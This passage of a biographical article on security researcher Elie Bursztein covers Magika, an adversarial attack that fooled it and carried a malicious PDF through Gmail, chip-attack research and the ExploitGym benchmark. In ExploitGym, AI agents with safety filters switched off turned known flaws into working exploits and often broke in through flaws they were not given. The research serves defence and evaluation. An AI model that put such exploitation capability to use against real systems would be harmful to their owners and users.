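The exercise suited Facade, since the volunteers deliberately went outside their own areas. Facade can't detect an employee who steals files they use in their job, and Google relies on other defences for that. It also doesn't cover AI agents, which have no co-workers or managers to compare them with. A model trained a year earlier did nearly as well as a newly trained one, even though people at Google often change teams and projects. The researchers published the code without the data, so outsiders can build a similar system but can't repeat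 the test.

### Magika

Magika uses deep learning to identify file types. An email service needs to know a file's type because thorough malware scanners specialise in one type, such as PDFs, and are too slow to run on everything. Older tools mostly rely on handwritten rules, which break easily. For example, the standard Unix tool, *file*, misidentified a snippet of JavaScript as plain text until someone removed the spaces around an equals sign.

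Magika reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file, and a small neural network picks the most likely file type. Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues (*Magika*, 2024) trained it on 24 million files of 113 types and tested it on another 1.2 million. Its average F1 score, which combines how often its answers are right with what share of the files of each type it finds, was 99%. That was 12% better than existing tools on the types they support, and 27% better on all the types in the test. It takes about 6 milliseconds per file on an ordinary processor, slower than *file* but faster than the other tools. Google uses it on hundreds of billions of Gmail and Drive files a week.

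The researchers left out of the test any files that an antivirus program had flagged as malicious, because malware writers often disguise the file type. The 99% therefore applies to files whose makers weren't trying to fool anyone, which is an important limit for security use.

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio et al., 2025) tested Magika against adversarial examples, which the researchers made by altering a few bytes in files. Bursztein and several of Magika's other developers co-wrote the paper. If Magika mistakes the type of a malicious file, Gmail may send the file to a scanner that isn't designed to catch it. The version of Magika in Gmail was identical to the one Google had published, so an attacker could study it in detail.

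The researchers fooled Magika 90% of the time across seven common file types by changing 13 bytes, and the files still worked. With Gmail's permission, they then sent a malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account, and it arrived. In this single demonstration, the PDF got past Gmail's other checks as well as Magika.

Most ways of protecting Magika with a private version that differs from the public one were weak. Retraining it from a different random starting point cut the success rate of attacks that changed ten bytes to 35%, but an attacker could raise the rate again by training several imitations and fooling all of them at once. Training on adversarial examples helped only against small changes and made the model less accurate on ordinary files.

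Scrambling the input with a secret key before the network reads it worked better. The researchers used only one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten, because more scrambling would have made the files too hard for the network to recognise. Against this version, an attacker who had trained 512 imitations of the network succeeded only 20% of the time, even when changing 50 bytes. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Gmail now uses it.

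Nasr and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem, since someone who obtained the private model or could test a great many files against it might still succeed. They also acknowledge that the number of bytes changed is a poor measure of an attacker's effort, because an attacker can simply change more of them. Magika's developers had never presented it as safe against such attacks, and had invited people to try them. Gmail adopted Magika because it recognised many important file types better than the older tools did, but its adoption also gave attackers a new target. Google's researchers found the weakness and fixed it before they published.

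### Securing AI systems

Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF) is a set of general guidelines for building and using AI systems safely. Bursztein says he was involved in developing it, but the claim rests on biographies on his own pages, which don't specify his role. On a podcast in September 2024 (Crawford, 2024, *The Future of AI Security with Elie Bursztein*), he stressed that language models need basic security practices and discussed how difficult it is to align them with ethical standards.

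Bursztein has also worked on the privacy and security of AI agents, which act on a computer by themselves. He co-authored *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security* (2026), which proposes that agents should follow the norms people expect in a given situation, and lists the research this would require. That year he also gave a talk on Capsem, an open-source tool that runs each AI coding agent in its own isolated virtual machine and controls its internet access.

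### Automated attacks

Bursztein has long used attacks to test defences, and AI makes it possible to automate more of them. In *Generalized Power Attacks against Crypto Hardware using Long-Range Deep Learning* (2024), he and his colleagues presented GPAM, a system for attacking chips that leak secret keys through small variations in their power use. Checking for such leaks normally requires an expert to adapt the method to each chip design. GPAM broke four hardened implementations of a digital signature scheme without manual tuning, and also worked on a protected version of AES. They intended it to help chip designers test their protections cheaply during development, and released the data and models.

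*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test from May 2026, measures whether AI agents can turn known software flaws into working attacks. It contains 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 193 in the Linux kernel and 185 in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Academic researchers designed the test. Bursztein and two Google colleagues were among the industry partners, who commented on the design, arranged access to models and helped run some of the experiments.

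For each task, an agent receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours to run unauthorized code, and proves this by retrieving a secret value. It must use the flaw it was given. The researchers first switched off standard protections, such as placing programs at unpredictable locations in memory, and then repeated the successful tasks with the protections on.

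| Model | Tasks solved, protections off | Still solved, protections on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 |

In some ways these scores understate what the models could do. Each model had one attempt per task, and in a longer run Claude Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks after two hours. Agents also often got in through a flaw they hadn't been given, which didn't count. Claude Mythos Preview did this 69 times and GPT-5.5 did it 90 times, so they were finding flaws as well as exploiting them. Some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit. AI companies have also released stronger models since May.

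However, the test removed obstacles that real attackers face. Attackers don't usually start with a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and the companies had turned off their safety filters for the researchers. With OpenAI's normal filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any task. The standard protections also stopped most of the attacks.

The results weaken one part of Bursztein's 2024 argument. He had counted on attackers having to understand a system and find a way in, and agents can now do some of that for them. But defenders can use the same ability to search their own code before anyone else does, and to work out which flaws are dangerous and repair those first. ThaiCERT reports Google's own figures, in which Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber found 55 confirmed flaws in V8, compared with 47 for the regular Gemini 3.5 Flash and 36 for Claude Opus 4.6, which was by then no longer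 Anthropic's strongest model. Finding a flaw helps defenders only if they repair it before an attacker uses it, and Google built Flash Cyber partly because AI agents can find flaws faster than administrators can fix them.

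## Collaborators, prizes and conference talks

### Co-authors

Bursztein is the ninth of 16 authors on *ExploitGym*, but early in his career his name usually came first. His website lists 75 academic papers. He is the first or only author of 19 of the 30 that appeared up to 2014, but only 6 of the 45 since. The change coincides with his move into management. His name comes last on 12 of the later papers, a place computer scientists often keep for the head of the group. The order doesn't always mean anything, though. He comes first on the 2024 paper about GPAM, the system for attacking chips, but its six authors are listed alphabetically.

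| Co-author | Joint papers | Years | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurt Thomas | 30 | 2014–2026 | Online crime, account security |
| Luca Invernizzi | 14 | 2016–2026 | Malware, online crime, machine learning |
| John Mitchell | 12 | 2009–2023 | CAPTCHAs, web security |
| Dan Boneh | 11 | 2009–2021 | Web security, passwords |
| Patrick Gage Kelley | 9 | 2019–2025 | Harassment, users at high risk |
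| Sunny Consolvo | 7 | 2014–2025 | Harassment, users at high risk |
| Michael Bailey | 7 | 2015–2021 | Internet measurement, online abuse |
| Jean-Michel Picod | 5 | 2010–2024 | Hardware, forensics, unwanted software |
| Nicholas Carlini | 3 | 2023–2026 | AI security |
| Milad Nasr | 3 | 2024–2026 | AI security |

The totals for Thomas, Invernizzi and Nasr each include one of Google's technical reports on its Gemini 1.5 and Imagen 3 models. Those reports have hundreds of authors, so being listed on the same one is poor evidence that two people worked together.

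Boneh and Mitchell, Bursztein's senior colleagues at Stanford, mostly worked with him separately. The three wrote only two papers together, one on a set of exercises for teaching web security and one on logging in safely from a computer the user doesn't trust. Most of his papers with either man had appeared by 2012, but Boneh worked with him on Password Checkup in 2019, and Mitchell was one of his 22 co-authors on a 2023 report on the security risks of generative AI.

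His main collaborator at Google has been Thomas, the first person he managed. Thomas co-wrote more than half of Bursztein's papers since 2014. He is first author on ten of them and Bursztein on two, so much of the work credited to Bursztein in biographies for these years is at least as much Thomas's.

Consolvo and Kelley study how people experience online threats. With Bursztein and others, they wrote about the security habits of people in US political campaigns and about how online content creators cope with harassment. Bailey, then at the University of Illinois, was Bursztein's most frequent university collaborator after Stanford.

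Besides co-writing five papers with Bursztein, Picod has given at least six conference talks with him. In 2010 they showed how to recover passwords and keys that Windows stores in encrypted form. Carlini and Nasr, who are more recent collaborators, worked with Bursztein on *ExploitGym* and on the attack that got past Magika, for which Nasr was first author.

### Prizes

Nine of Bursztein's papers have won prizes at academic conferences:

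| Year | Prize | Paper | First author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | WISTP, best paper | *Probabilistic Protocol Identification for Hard to Classify Protocol* | Bursztein |
| 2011 | IEEE Security and Privacy, best student paper | *OpenConflict* | Bursztein |
| 2015 | IEEE Security and Privacy, distinguished practical paper | *Ad Injection at Scale* | Kurt Thomas |
| 2015 | World Wide Web Conference, best student paper | *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* | Joseph Bonneau |
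| 2017 | Crypto, best paper | *The First Collision for Full SHA-1* | Marc Stevens |
| 2019 | CHI, best paper | *They Don't Leave Us Alone Anywhere We Go* | Nithya Sambasivan |
| 2019 | USENIX Security, distinguished paper | *Protecting Accounts from Credential Stuffing* | Kurt Thomas |
| 2021 | USENIX Security, distinguished paper | *Why Wouldn't Someone Think of Democracy as a Target?* | Sunny Consolvo |
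| 2023 | ACNS, best workshop paper | *Hybrid Post-Quantum Signatures in Hardware Security Keys* | Diana Ghinea |

He was first author on only two of these, both from before he joined Google. The subjects vary widely. The 2015 paper on ad injection is about software that inserts advertisements into the web pages people visit, and the CHI paper is about digital abuse of women in South Asia.

In 2017, the SHA-1 collision won the best paper award at Crypto, which CWI announced in *CRYPTO 2017 Best Paper Award for breaking SHA-1 security standard* (2017), and the Pwnie for best cryptographic attack. The Pwnies are awards from the hacking community, and Pwnie Awards' *The 2017 Pwnie Winner For Best Cryptographic Attack* (2017) credits all five authors.

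Bursztein's biographies also list the 2015 Applied Networking Research Prize of the Internet Research Task Force, for a study of how well email is protected in transit. The year is wrong, and it is debatable whether he shared the prize. Eggert (2016), in *ANRP presentations at IETF-95*, announced it as a 2016 prize, one of six chosen from 53 nominations, and named Zakir Durumeric, the first of the paper's ten authors, as the winner. Schiess (2016), in *Bailey and team win 2016 Applied Networking Research Prize*, a University of Illinois notice, treats it as a prize for the whole team.

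Biographies of Bursztein differ on how many best-paper awards he has won. Black Hat's 2019 biography lists six, which matches the table if it was written before the USENIX conference that August. An undated biography lists eight, which would fit a date after the 2021 prize, but it also mentions only "over fifty" papers, fewer than the 60 or more in the 2019 version. The current biography on the RSA Conference's website lists "more than ten". Adding the Pwnie and the networking prize to the nine in the table would make eleven, but this biography lists the Pwnie separately as an industry award.

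Bursztein is also planning a book on innovation. In December 2025, readers could still sign up on its website for news of the launch. The site's *About the Author* page lists more than 15 years at Google, which is about a year too long because he joined in late 2011. He also founded the Etteilla Foundation, a non-profit that preserves and promotes the heritage of playing cards.

### Early talks

Bursztein lists 36 conference talks from 2009 to 2026. He gave nearly half of them at Black Hat or at DEF CON, a hacker conference held in Las Vegas the same week as Black Hat.

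Nearly all of his eight talks up to 2014 were about ways to break computer systems. At Black Hat in 2009, he and Hristo Bojinov described security flaws in the web pages people use to manage devices such as routers. Later talks covered Windows passwords, CAPTCHAs and cheating in online games. In 2011, he, Picod and two others presented OWADE, a forensic tool that reconstructs someone's online activity from the data on their computer.

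### The Hearthstone tool

In August 2014, Bursztein and Celine Bursztein spoke at DEF CON about Hearthstone, Blizzard Entertainment's online card game. In the abstract on InfoconDB's *I am a legend* (2014) page, they promised to release their tools at the conference, including one that predicted which cards an opponent would play.

Each player builds a deck of 30 cards before the game, and the opponent doesn't know what is in it. The 465 available cards allowed an enormous number of possible decks, but the decks people played were much alike, because some cards work best together, others are too weak to use, and many players copy decks they find online. On one fan site, a single card appeared in 84% of the decks for one type of character.

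In a 2016 research paper, *I am a legend*, Bursztein explained how the tool predicted an opponent's cards. The tool learned from 50,000 recorded games. For each game, it listed every possible pair of cards the opponent had played, regardless of order, so cards A, B and C gave the pairs AB, AC and BC. It then counted how often each pair occurred across all the games. During a new game, it read the opponent's cards from a log on the player's computer and ranked the cards most likely to follow. Versions that used groups of three cards, or took account of the order, did worse.

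By turn two, the tool's best guess was right 66% of the time, and between turns three and five it was right up to 96% of the time. A guess counted as right if the opponent played the card later in the game. So the tool was good at working out what was in a deck, which is easier than predicting the next move.

Bursztein had emailed Blizzard before the conference, but the message didn't reach the right person. The Hearthstone team contacted him afterwards. In *I am a legend*, a blog post from that September, Bursztein (2014) wrote that they liked his analysis of which cards were too strong but objected to the prediction tool. They thought it would give its users an unfair advantage and make the game less fun by making decisions for them. He agreed not to release the tool, despite the time he had spent on it, and also withheld the full set of recorded games.

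Bursztein kept the finished program from cheats but published the method, so a skilled programmer could still write one. PC Gamer's *Hearthstone hacked by Google's anti-hacking chief but he won't release it* pointed out that someone else would almost certainly work out how to build such a tool and might be less scrupulous.

The card analysis compared each card's cost to play with the value of its abilities. It ranked Soulfire as the most overpowered of 134 cards, and Blizzard raised Soulfire's cost in September 2014. *How to find automatically hearthstone undervalued cards* (2014) presents this change as validation of the method. The change is weak evidence because it concerns a single card and Blizzard could have noticed the problem from its own data.

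### The dropped USB drives

Bursztein's 2016 Black Hat talk was about an experiment that tested whether security testers can, as they like to boast, break into any company by leaving infected USB drives in its car park for employees to find. *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find*, by Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues, gives the details. Bursztein was sixth of the seven authors, most of whom were at the University of Illinois.

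In April 2015, eight students dropped 297 drives at 30 places on the university's campus, including car parks, hallways, classrooms and pavements. They pretended to tie their shoelaces so that nobody would notice them leaving the drives. The drives seemed to contain personal files, business documents or exam papers, but every file was a web page. When someone opened one on a computer that was online, it loaded an image from the researchers' server, which recorded the visit. The page also explained the study and offered $10 for answering a survey. It didn't run any program on the person's computer.

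| Appearance of the drive | Drives opened | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keys attached | 32 of 60 | 53% |
| Labelled as exam solutions | 30 of 60 | 50% |
| Labelled "confidential" | 29 of 58 | 50% |
| No label | 27 of 60 | 45% |
| Return address | 17 of 59 | 29% |

People opened files on 135 of the drives (45%), the first in less than six minutes and the median in 6.9 hours. By the end of the week, 290 drives were no longer where the students had left them, so Tischer and colleagues estimated the attack's success rate at between 45% and 98%.

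The upper figure is too high because it includes everyone who took a drive, whether or not they plugged it in. The researchers counted 36 drives that people handed in without connecting them, which lowers the maximum to about 86%. The lower figure may be too low for attacks that don't require anyone to open a file. A criminal can reprogram a USB drive to act as a keyboard and type commands as soon as someone plugs it in, and the experiment could not detect people who plugged in a drive but opened nothing.

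Tempting labels made no clear difference. People opened fewer of the drives with a return address, probably because they could contact the owner without looking inside. A gap that large between these drives and the unlabelled ones would arise by chance about one time in ten. Chance is a less likely explanation when they are compared with all the other drives combined, half of which people opened.

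Of the 62 people who answered the survey, 68% said they had wanted to return the drive and 18% said they were curious. But among 33 people who agreed to share their data and had found a drive with personal files, almost as many first opened the holiday photos (13) as the owner's CV (14), the obvious place for contact details. Most of those surveyed had taken no precautions. Five had used a computer they were willing to sacrifice, and one of the five said the computer belonged to the university.

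Bursztein said at Black Hat that almost half of those who found a drive had plugged it in, according to Silicon UK's *Experiment Finds Half Of 'Lost' USB Sticks Will Be Plugged In*. That is a fair summary, since people plugged in 135 of the 290 drives taken, or 47%. Bursztein (2016) was less careful in his blog post, *Concerns about usb security are real*. He gave the share of dropped drives that were plugged in as 48% instead of 45%, and his headline applied that figure to drives found in car parks, where the rate was 53%.

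He also wrote that everyone is vulnerable to this attack, but an experiment on one campus can't show that, and nearly all the survey's respondents were students. When the trade association CompTIA had 200 drives dropped in busy public places in four cities, people opened only 17% of them.

Bursztein advised companies to train their staff, ban USB drives or block unknown devices. The study gives little support for training, because the people who plugged in drives had much the same security habits as others at the university. Bursztein himself questioned whether security education prevents breaches.

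### From attack to defence

At DEF CON in 2016, Bursztein, Celine Bursztein and Picod demonstrated a poker cheating device that looked like a mobile phone and read the cards with hidden sensors. The next year, Elie Bursztein explained the SHA-1 attack at Black Hat and DEF CON in *How we created the first SHA-1 collision* (Bursztein, 2017), and gave a talk with Picod and Rémi Audebert on breaking into encrypted USB drives. In 2019 and 2020, he and Picod showed how deep learning can help extract secrets from chips, the approach behind GPAM.

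By then he was also speaking regularly about defence, often to companies and officials. He discussed lessons from protecting Gmail at USENIX's Enigma conference in 2016. He spoke at the RSA Conference, a large industry event in San Francisco, on AI and fraud in 2018 and on malicious Gmail attachments in 2020. He has also spoken several times at a security forum in Lille, France, including in 2023 on how AI keeps malware out of Gmail.

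Since 2022, defence has been his main subject. He returned to Black Hat in 2025 to give two talks, each with several colleagues. One was about Facade, and the other was about software that autonomously investigates security incidents and searches for intruders. In 2026 he presented Capsem, the tool for isolating AI coding agents, at the [un]prompted conference in San Francisco.
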